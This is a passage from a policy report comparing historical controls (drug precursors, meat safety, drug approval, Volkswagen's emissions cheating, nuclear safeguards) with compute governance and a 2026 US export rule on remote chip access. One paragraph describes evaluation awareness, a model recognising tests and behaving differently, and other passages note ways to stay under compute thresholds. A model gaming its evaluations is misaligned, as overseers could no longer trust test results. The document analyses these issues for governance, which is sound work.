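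A passport shows who someone is, but not what they plan to do. The shell-company experiment separated identity from purpose unusually clearly, because the risky customers mentioned their suspicious line of work in the first email. Firms that answered them mostly followed the same identity routine as before. Even if the firms had followed that routine perfectly, they would have documented who the customer was without examining the customer's purpose.

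DNA companies can judge a customer's purpose better than banks can, because the order contains the sequence and software can compare it with known dangerous sequences. An order for chips contains no such information, so a compute provider with know-your-customer checks would have to take the stated purpose largely on trust. An identity check would still help against a hostile state renting through a front company, if it identified the front company's owner and not just a representative. It would do little about a well-known developer whose next model turned out to be dangerous.

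## Upstream and downstream controls in drugs, food, cars and nuclear materials

A covert test measures what a check catches that day, but not how people change their behaviour over the following years as they learn where the check is. To study that, researchers need records from before and after a government moved a control, or from two controls that ran at the same time. Such records exist for methamphetamine, meat, medicines, cars and nuclear materials.

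### Methamphetamine: suppliers and pharmacies

Most recipes for methamphetamine need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. An illicit laboratory can be tiny, but making these two precursors takes a complex industrial process, so only a few producers do it. As with AI chips, a government can act on those producers upstream or on the many buyers downstream.

The US government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors in mid-1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled while its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. If the highest price and lowest purity coincided, the pure drug cost 13.5 times as much as before. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The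 study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The shortage didn't last. The price returned to its old level within four months, though the drug was still less pure than before. Purity, admissions and arrests nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of precursor controls, including this one. They note that hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change at the same time, so a general shift in drug use is unlikely to have caused the drop. But a federal rule on the same chemicals also took effect in 1995, and another study in the review attributes a 48 per cent fall in Californian admissions to that rule. The two studies are probably measuring much the same event, and it is hard to say how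 much each measure contributed.

The later controls applied to pharmacies. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing the precursors. Shops had to limit purchases and keep the products out of customers' reach. Most states also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. These customer checks were much like those proposed for compute providers.

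The states passed their laws at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare the change in states that had just passed a law with the change elsewhere over the same months. A single before-and-after comparison would have been less reliable, because the number of laboratories found had begun to fall nationally before most of the laws existed. They estimate that the laws cut the monthly number found in a state by about five, or 36 per cent, from an average of 13.9. Most of the drop was in small and medium laboratories, so production capacity fell by less, about 26 per cent.

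Users saw little change. Estimates of the change in price ranged from a rise of $2.89 a gram to a fall of $1.83, against an average price of $49, and none was distinguishable from zero. If anything, purity rose slightly. The share of workplace drug tests that came back positive did not change, and the data were good enough to rule out a change of more than a tenth. Hospital tests and arrests showed no clear effect, although those estimates were less precise.

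Dobkin and colleagues counted the laboratories that police discovered. This number equals the number operating multiplied by the detection rate. In their example, if the number operating falls by half while the police get 10 per cent better at finding them, discoveries fall by only 45 per cent. An AI regulator that counted the undeclared training runs it caught would face the same ambiguity.

### Where the methamphetamine came from instead

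Displacement happens when an activity moves to a place or method that a control doesn't reach. American drug officials estimated that in 2004 smaller domestic laboratories supplied only about 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used. Cutting that production by a quarter would remove only roughly 9 per cent of the supply if nobody replaced it, but Mexican producers apparently did. Seizures at the south-western border rose by 19 per cent between 2004 and 2006, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35 per cent.

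Freylejer and Orr measured this substitution in a 2023 study that Giommoni and colleagues summarise. The controls raised the cost of domestic production by 114 to 190 per cent. Near the border, imports then grew from around 60 per cent of the market to between 75 and 85 per cent. In the areas farthest from it, they grew from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. The switch to imports removed 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused.

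Stricter retail rules had much the same result. Mississippi made the medicines available only on prescription in 2010, and laboratory seizures fell by an estimated 50 per cent in one study and 77 per cent in another. In one of these studies, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on price and concluded that the law was unlikely to change use much because production could move out of state.

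In the review, 7 of 12 measures aimed at wholesalers or rogue companies were effective, compared with 7 of 25 aimed at retail sales. This does not show that controls on suppliers always beat controls on buyers. If the 37 measures were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. However, some of the retail successes consist only of fewer laboratories, with no benefit to users, which makes the retail record look better than it was.

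Wholesale controls on chemicals used to make drugs seem to fail when few producers use the regulated product. A 1989 rule on pure acetic anhydride, which heroin producers need, was followed by a 93 per cent rise in the price of heroin and a disruption lasting two to five years. A 2005 rule on mixtures containing the same chemical had no measurable effect, probably because few producers were using them. The most durable result followed a 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, which is used to make cocaine. Some measures of cocaine use and harm stayed low for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues want to see this result confirmed elsewhere, because if the rule cut production in South America, other countries that import cocaine from there should also have had a shortage.

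Drug producers exploited exemptions in precursor controls. A 1988 American law covered the precursors as bulk powder but not as tablets. When later laws covered tablets, they exempted blister packs, and producers switched to whichever form was still easy to buy. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports that the pattern has continued. Traffickers relied increasingly on one family of chemicals between 2014 and 2021, then appear to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in some countries after some chemicals in that family came under international control. A compute threshold similarly exempts training runs just below it.

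The time to recovery doesn't carry over to AI. A methamphetamine producer uses up precursors with every batch, so a cut-off reduces production within weeks. A developer who already owns chips can keep using them for years, and a finished model needs no further training. But a new source of advanced chips takes far longer to build than a new source of pseudoephedrine. A chip cut-off would therefore probably take effect more slowly than the 1995 action, and its effects would last longer.

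### Meat: testing the product or controlling the process

A meat company can use tests of finished products as a release gate, holding back any batch that fails. But contamination is often rare and patchy, so sampling can miss it. Suppose 1 per cent of the units in a batch are contaminated and an inspector tests 60 of them at random with a perfect test. The chance that all 60 are clean and the batch passes is 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent.

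| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 60 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

Laboratory tests usually destroy the sample, so a company can't test everything. The American food company Pillsbury faced this problem in the 1960s, when it was making food for astronauts. Testing enough of a batch to be confident it was safe would have used up a large part of it. Pillsbury instead controlled the production process, a method now known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

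A slaughterhouse using this method identifies the steps where contamination can enter or where workers can remove it, such as skinning, gutting and chilling. It sets a measurable limit for each critical step, for instance a temperature, and monitors it all day. If a reading is outside the limit, staff correct the process and hold back the affected meat. Government inspectors check the records and still take samples, but they now use them to test whether the process works. Sampling suits that purpose better because a fault that contaminates 1 per cent of every batch has a 55 per cent chance of escaping one set of 60 samples, but only a 5 per cent chance of escaping five sets.

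American inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which can't reveal bacteria. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from a restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. A federal rule of July 1996 required every federally inspected meat and poultry plant to adopt HACCP, starting with large plants in 1998 and reaching the smallest in 2000. The rule also limited how often government samples could test positive for *Salmonella*.

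Contamination fell at first. In surveys before the rule, the Food Safety and Inspection Service, the federal meat inspectorate, found *Salmonella* on about 20 per cent of chicken carcasses and in 7.5 per cent of ground beef. Its early tests at large plants under the rule found the bacteria on roughly 11 per cent of chickens. The rate in ground beef kept falling and was below 3 per cent a few years later, but the rate on chickens had risen again to about 16 per cent by 2005.

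The rule's effect is harder to establish than that of the state drug laws. It applied to the whole country, so there was no comparison group. The earlier surveys also used different sampling methods from the later compliance tests. Plants were changing their methods for other reasons too, including fear of lawsuits after the 1993 outbreak. Reported *Salmonella* infections in people barely fell over the following decade, though many of those infections come from eggs, vegetables and other foods.

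The plants that the government tested also could not control some of the contamination. Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company, failed the *Salmonella* tests three times, and the government tried to close its plant. The company argued that the bacteria had arrived in the meat it bought. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that the tests did not show whether the plant's own conditions were insanitary, and the government could no longer close a plant just for failing them. A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model could make a similar argument about a fault in the model.

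The limits for chicken also covered only whole carcasses and ground meat, although many shoppers buy breasts and thighs. *Salmonella* was present in 26 per cent of such parts across the industry, according to *Intensified Sampling in Response to a Salmonella Heidelberg Outbreak*, which describes an outbreak that inspectors linked to several plants of one poultry company. The inspectorate published limits for parts in 2016. It also planned to sample every eligible plant throughout the year, instead of taking occasional sets of samples on consecutive days. A plant that knows inspectors have started a set can take extra care until they finish, as inspection games predict.

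Process control looks attractive for AI because an overseer could monitor training steps such as data filtering, but nobody yet knows a set of training conditions that guarantees a harmless model. Food scientists, by contrast, know how quickly a given temperature kills *Salmonella*, so a thermometer reading is evidence about the meat's safety. A record showing that a developer followed its procedures is therefore much weaker evidence than a slaughterhouse's temperature log.

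### Medicines: what a demanding release gate misses

Few products face stricter checks before sale than medicines. A company must usually show in clinical trials that a new medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it. Downing and colleagues (2017), in the medical journal *JAMA*, followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. The FDA's median review took 311 days, according to Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news service ecancer. By comparison, SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra.

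Even so, 71 of the 222 medicines, or 32 per cent, later had at least one safety event. The researchers counted 123 events over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in 61 of them and issued a safety communication to doctors or the public in 59. Only three were withdrawals from the market. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

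This is largely because drug trials before approval are small and short. Most of the main trials behind an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. If a side effect strikes one patient in 5,000, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody in a trial of 1,000 will have it. If a million people then take the medicine, about 200 of them will. Harm that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial, however many patients take part.

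Many of the events behind the 32 per cent led doctors to use a medicine more carefully but did not show that the FDA should have refused it, so the figure is not the FDA's miss rate. By the strictest measure, withdrawal, the FDA wrongly approved three of the 222 medicines, or 1.4 per cent. The study also leaves out the dangerous medicines that the FDA turned down. With three withdrawals, the FDA would have caught 90 per cent of dangerous medicines if it had rejected 27 (an invented figure), but only half if it had rejected three.

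The result also depends a lot on how an event is defined. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer medicines that the FDA approved on early evidence from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69 per cent) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But that count includes ordinary new warnings, which 33 of the medicines received and which Downing and colleagues left out. At most 12 of the 52 medicines (23 per cent) had the kinds of event that they counted.

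Downing and colleagues also found that medicines the FDA approved close to its legal deadline had safety events at about twice the rate of other medicines. Reviewers may miss more under time pressure, or difficult applications may take longer to review. Either explanation would be a problem for a pre-release review of AI models with a fixed deadline, which most AI companies would want.

A medicine is easier to assess than an AI model in one respect, because the molecule on sale is the one tested in the trial, while a hosted model may change after its assessment. But AI companies can learn from use much faster, since millions of people may try a new model in its first week, while use of a medicine grows over years. Rare faults in a model could therefore cause harm within days, but could also be found that quickly if someone is recording them.

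### Cars that recognised the test

Car makers have to pass a laboratory emissions test before they can sell a new model. The car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Fixed conditions make results comparable between cars, but they also let a manufacturer know exactly what the regulator will measure.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work and published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when the researchers tested them in a California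 government laboratory.

Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but further tests showed that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 it admitted that software in the cars recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The test covered every new model but had not detected the excess emissions. About half a million such cars were on American roads and about 11 million worldwide, and the first had gone on sale in the United States more than six years before the admission.

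Three cars were enough to expose the cheating because each served as its own comparison, though they were far too few to estimate how common cheating was. When a car passes the test on rollers but emits 20 times the limit on the road, the difference must lie in the conditions or in how the car responds to them. The BMW's results made it less likely that the instruments were at fault.

Regulators had reason to expect this kind of cheating. In 1998 the makers of about 1.3 million heavy diesel engines settled a US case over software that raised emissions outside the official test. That settlement led the same university to develop portable emissions instruments, but about fifteen years passed before anyone used such equipment on the Volkswagens.

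Cheating explained only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation compared official carbon dioxide figures in Europe with drivers' own fuel records. Real emissions were about 9 per cent above the official figures for cars from 2001 and about 40 per cent above for cars from 2015. Much of the increase in the gap was legal, because manufacturers had learned to prepare and tune cars for the test. A regulator relying only on the official figures would have thought cars were improving much faster than they were.

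In 2017 the European Union added a road test to the approval of new car models. Traffic, weather and driving style vary, so the first version allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU later lowered this to 1.43. The allowance reduces false alarms but lets some excess emissions pass. An AI evaluator who replaces a standard test with realistic tasks faces the same trade-off.

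Evaluation awareness closely resembles Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, but Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect the tests. A model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending or even knowing it, so fines and prosecutions, which helped to change the car industry, would have less effect. The researchers could also hire a car and measure its exhaust without the maker's consent. Outsiders can similarly test a hosted model by sending it ordinary-looking work, but not a model that the developer uses only internally.

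### Nuclear materials: declared and undeclared sites

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that none has gone missing. The check relies on material accounting, in which the operator takes the opening stock for each part of a plant, adds deliveries and subtracts shipments. The result should equal the closing stock. Inspectors verify the figures by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and use cameras and seals to monitor it between visits.

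The IAEA has explicit detection goals, which AI oversight still lacks. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The goal is to detect the loss within a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it would need enrichment first. For the more sensitive cases, the agency's planners usually aim for a 90 per cent chance of detection and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

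Measurement error makes the goal hard to reach in large plants. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms. For inspectors to detect a loss with 95 per cent probability and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or around 260 kilograms, which is 33 significant quantities. If they drew up the balance every month with the same percentage error, they could detect a loss of about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. They therefore need cameras and seals to help detect smaller losses. An operator could similarly hide some computing work within the measurement error of a data centre's power meter.

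In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors found no declared material missing. The country had been a party to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, a United Nations resolution let inspectors go wherever they wanted. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including major undeclared plants. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

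The check had a high detection rate at declared locations but did not cover any others, so more frequent or more accurate accounting would have changed nothing. The old system still had some value, because Iraq had to build a second, very expensive supply of uranium instead of taking declared material. Iraq did plan to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel for a bomb after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but the war interrupted the work.

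The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. States under the protocol must also declare related research, uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some exports. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The aim is to check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

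The results are encouraging but limited. In 2004, soon after its protocol came into force, South Korea disclosed enrichment experiments that its scientists had kept from the agency. It probably did so because inspectors were now likely to find them. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and foreign intelligence services identified a secret reactor in Syria before Israel bombed it in 2007. Neither country had the protocol in force at the time, so these better-known cases don't test it directly. No one can calculate the protocol's detection rate, because the number of secret sites still hidden is unknown.

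Material accounting suits chips fairly well, but not models. Copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place, so a stocktake can't reveal the theft as it could with missing plutonium. Software also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that a cloth can pick up years later.

### The five cases side by side

| Control | Coverage | Detection | Delay | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
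| Action against precursor suppliers, 1995 | Apparently a large share of supply, judging by the effect | Not measured | Immediate effect, mostly gone in 18 months | To new sources |
| Limits on retail sales, 2004–2006 | Mainly small domestic laboratories | Not measured; laboratories found fell by 36% | No recovery in the number of laboratories within a year | To imports from Mexico |
| Process control and sampling of meat | All federally inspected plants, but no *Salmonella* limits for chicken parts until 2016 | 60 samples find 1% contamination 45% of the time | Hours for process readings, days for laboratory results | Little evidence |
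| Approval of medicines | Nearly all new medicines on lawful sale | Unknown; 32% had a later safety event | Median of 4.2 years to the first event | Little evidence |
| Laboratory test of cars | All new models | None for Volkswagen's software | More than six years | To driving conditions outside the test |
| Nuclear material accounting | Declared material only | Goal of about 90% for sensitive material | Goal of one month to one year; years for Iraq's secret plants | To undeclared sites |

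Controls covered nearly all companies that wanted to sell openly in a large market. Drug companies and car makers submit their products for testing because they can't sell to American or European customers without approval. A leading AI developer that sells to the public is in much the same position. If it evades controls, it will most likely do so as car makers did, by making its product do well under known test conditions. Iraq and the methamphetamine producers are better comparisons for a state or group that trains a model in secret.

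The cost of an alternative seems to have mattered more than how strict the control was. Mexican suppliers could quickly replace American laboratories, so even controls that more than doubled domestic costs barely changed the street price. Iraq's alternative took years and a lot of money, and the programme had not produced a weapon by 1991. For computing power, the comparable cost is what a developer would pay to get the same chips beyond the regulator's reach.

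The Volkswagen software, the late side effects and Iraq's secret plants also came to light through sources outside the original checks, namely a drive on public roads, patients' records and inspections with far wider powers. In each case, somebody could examine the product or site independently of the people who had approved it. An AI release gate would need someone with the same independent access to the model.

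## Rules for chips and compute providers, and how much they cover

The price a developer would have to pay for chips beyond a regulator's reach depends on which chips and providers the rules cover. For several years, American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but did little to stop them from renting the same chips in other countries. A November 2026 rule is meant to close that gap, but it is much narrower than the schemes researchers had proposed for compute providers.

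### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. As a securer, a provider protects its data centres and its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it records who rents large amounts of computing power and how much they use, so that the government can find out. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are doing what they claim. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

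They argued that providers could do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. The workload experiments support this for undisguised jobs, though most of the experiments used small machines.

Egan and Heim (2023) had already described how compute providers could keep such records in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government set a compute threshold that only developers of the most advanced models would cross, and revise it as technology changed. Providers would have to identify customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. They considered this more precise than restricting chip sales. Banks have a similar duty to identify customers, and their lax screening in covert tests suggests that inspectors would need to check whether compute providers comply.

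### What became of the earlier American rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department proposed that rule in January 2024, and in September it proposed another that would require quarterly reports on training runs and clusters. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

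A week earlier, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS instead warned chip suppliers that a data centre training models for Chinese companies might be serving military or intelligence purposes.

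That warning was not a general ban on renting. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of AI chips, while data centres in the region supplied computing power to China. The purpose of American policy had also narrowed. Under the 2023 order, the government would have learned about powerful models regardless of who trained them, whereas the export rules that replaced it depend mainly on where a customer comes from.

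### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS released its interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule controls who gets computing power but does not require any check on whether a model is safe. A data centre in Norway may need a licence to let a Chinese company use 1,000 advanced chips for weather forecasting. But it needs no licence under this rule to let a French company use them to train a model that could help someone make a pathogen, unless a restricted company is involved.

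The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals 758 H100s or 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, by National Law Review's calculation. Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

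Suppose a server maker wants to sell chips to an operator with data centres in Norway and Sweden. One of the operator's customers, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, counts as restricted because of its parent and rents 400 H100s in each country. If the two sites pool their resources and share work over a network, the rule treats them as linked data centres. The customer's total is then about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold, so the sale needs a licence. If the sites were separate, neither would exceed the threshold.

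The rule does not settle whether an operator must add together the chips rented by two unrelated Chinese companies that rent 400 each, according to *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The supplier also has to consider its customer's customers. The rule can apply to a data centre if a German company with no Chinese owner rents chips there to train a model for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this interpretation from the rule's preamble.

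Suppliers cannot protect themselves by avoiding questions. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS expects suppliers to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, the rule treats this as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The supplier must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before going ahead, so an operator cannot avoid scrutiny simply by withholding information.

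The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts giving restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats this as a new transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. Whoever possesses the chips then needs a licence, even if they did not import them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers shipping without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement.

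Operators already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that this period will end on 17 February 2027. The firm also notes that this provision refers to a "significant volume of compute power" without defining it, so some operators may not know whether the deadline applies to them.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must name the parties and their parents and give the product, its TPP, the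 quantity and the date. From these reports, BIS could tell which American companies' subsidiaries had received chips there, but not what they were computing.

### How much training fits under the threshold

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not limit how much computing a customer can do over time. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, FLOP per second. The calculation below assumes that the chips reach 40 per cent of this peak speed, or 3 × 10^17. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest of its Llama 3 models, which makes this a reasonable assumption. The time needed for 10^25 FLOP is then

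10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days.

| Size of training run | Time on 758 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP (the retraining that undid a data filter in the protein experiment) | 80 seconds |
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU threshold) | 386 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers would halve these times, because an H100 handles them twice as fast and its TPP stays the same.

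DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed for this kind of work but slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 chips would need about five months for the same run. A company just below the threshold could therefore train a very capable model, although it could not keep up with developers using 10^26 FLOP every year.

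The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. Biden's order set a cluster threshold about 130 times as high because it was meant to find the largest American clusters. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders let a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A cluster of 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt, based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate of the chip's power use, so inspectors would be unlikely to spot it from outside a large data centre.

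A company could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. If it managed to train across all ten sites, the chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days. Connecting the sites to work on one model might legally make them linked data centres, but the rule does not create a common register of rentals that would reveal the arrangement.

### Training that the rule does not cover

The main test applies only to certain combinations of customer and place. The chips in the table's cases fall under American export controls unless stated otherwise.

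| Who is training, and where | Is a licence needed under the 12 million TPP test? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Norway | Yes |
| A Chinese company renting 500 H100s at one unlinked site in Norway | No, if the site has no other restricted customers |
| A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in the United States | No |
| A French company training its own model on 10,000 H100s in France, with no restricted customer | No |
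| The same French company training a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| An American developer using its own chips in the United States | No |
| A Chinese company using Chinese-designed chips in China | No |

A 2023 rule may cover some cases below the threshold. BIS now interprets it as already requiring a licence when a restricted company uses more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. If the 500 chips in the second row made up more than half of the site's capacity, BIS would regard supplying them as restricted.

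Export controls leave a gap for data centres in the United States because chips installed there have not been exported. The identification rule proposed in 2024 would have required American providers to identify foreign customers who rent these chips. A Chinese company renting them could still face other American laws, and an American court could order the provider to hand over its records, so this would be a risky way to hide a training run.

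### Concentration and developers with their own chips

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about 63 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. That figure covers ordinary websites and databases as well as AI, so it doesn't directly measure who controls AI chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems. As of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing power in the data was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so a few unrecorded clusters could shift these shares considerably. Companies have also built a great deal of capacity since then.

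The largest system in their data was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, which the AI developer xAI had built for its own use. Google also trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres. A customer check attached to rental contracts would not apply to either company. Even if the law made such companies check their own research teams, the identity check would be trivial, and the companies would have to verify their own compliance and enforce the rules on themselves.

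A duty on everyone running a large AI cluster in the United States would have covered about 75 per cent of the computing power in the data, if no cluster escaped notice. If developers did 40 per cent of large training runs on their own machines (an invented share), a duty on rentals alone would have covered about 45 per cent.

The November rule is meant to limit the computing power available to companies from restricted countries, so its coverage should be measured as a share of those companies' computing power. China is by far the most important of these countries for AI. If Chinese companies had used every machine in China and rented every machine outside China and the United States, the rented machines would have made up 10/(10 + 15), or 40 per cent, of their computing power. If they had rented a third of those overseas machines, the share would have been about 18 per cent. Both figures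 exclude chips they rented in America.

These figures could understate the importance of overseas computing. Overseas data centres have newer chips than Chinese companies can lawfully buy, and capacity in Malaysia has grown quickly. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion of the Diffusion Rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. He compared that to Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and said much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

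Some chips are beyond the practical reach of American rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private analysts expected more. BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risks violating American export controls, but it can't send inspectors into Chinese data centres to enforce that. If the November rule made renting abroad much harder, it would give Chinese companies more reason to buy Huawei's chips.

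There is also still a lawful way to buy some American chips directly. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS normally refuses licences for direct sales to restricted countries, but considers some lower-performance chips for China and Macau case by case.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling takes chips out of the view of lawful providers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls. Both figures are estimates, because successful smuggling leaves few records.

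The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving, but even the lowest estimate is large enough to matter for training. If 10,000 H100s ran in one place at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. With the median estimate of chips, it would take about two days. Smugglers probably deliver chips in smaller lots to many buyers, who would find it hard to combine them.

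Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and American authorities are investigating whether it also smuggled chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for records in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The case is unresolved, but it shows a weakness in relying on providers to check customers, since the provider may itself be a suspect.

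Governments could track the chips directly. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two would help to reveal missing chips. If a data centre imported 10,000 H100s but drew only enough power for 2,000, its operator would have to explain the difference. Some US senators want the Commerce Department to track chips as well. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes one bill that would do this, the Chip Security Act, and describes the security mechanisms it would require on chips as untested and potentially infeasible (SIA, 2026).

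### Privacy and the burden on lawful customers

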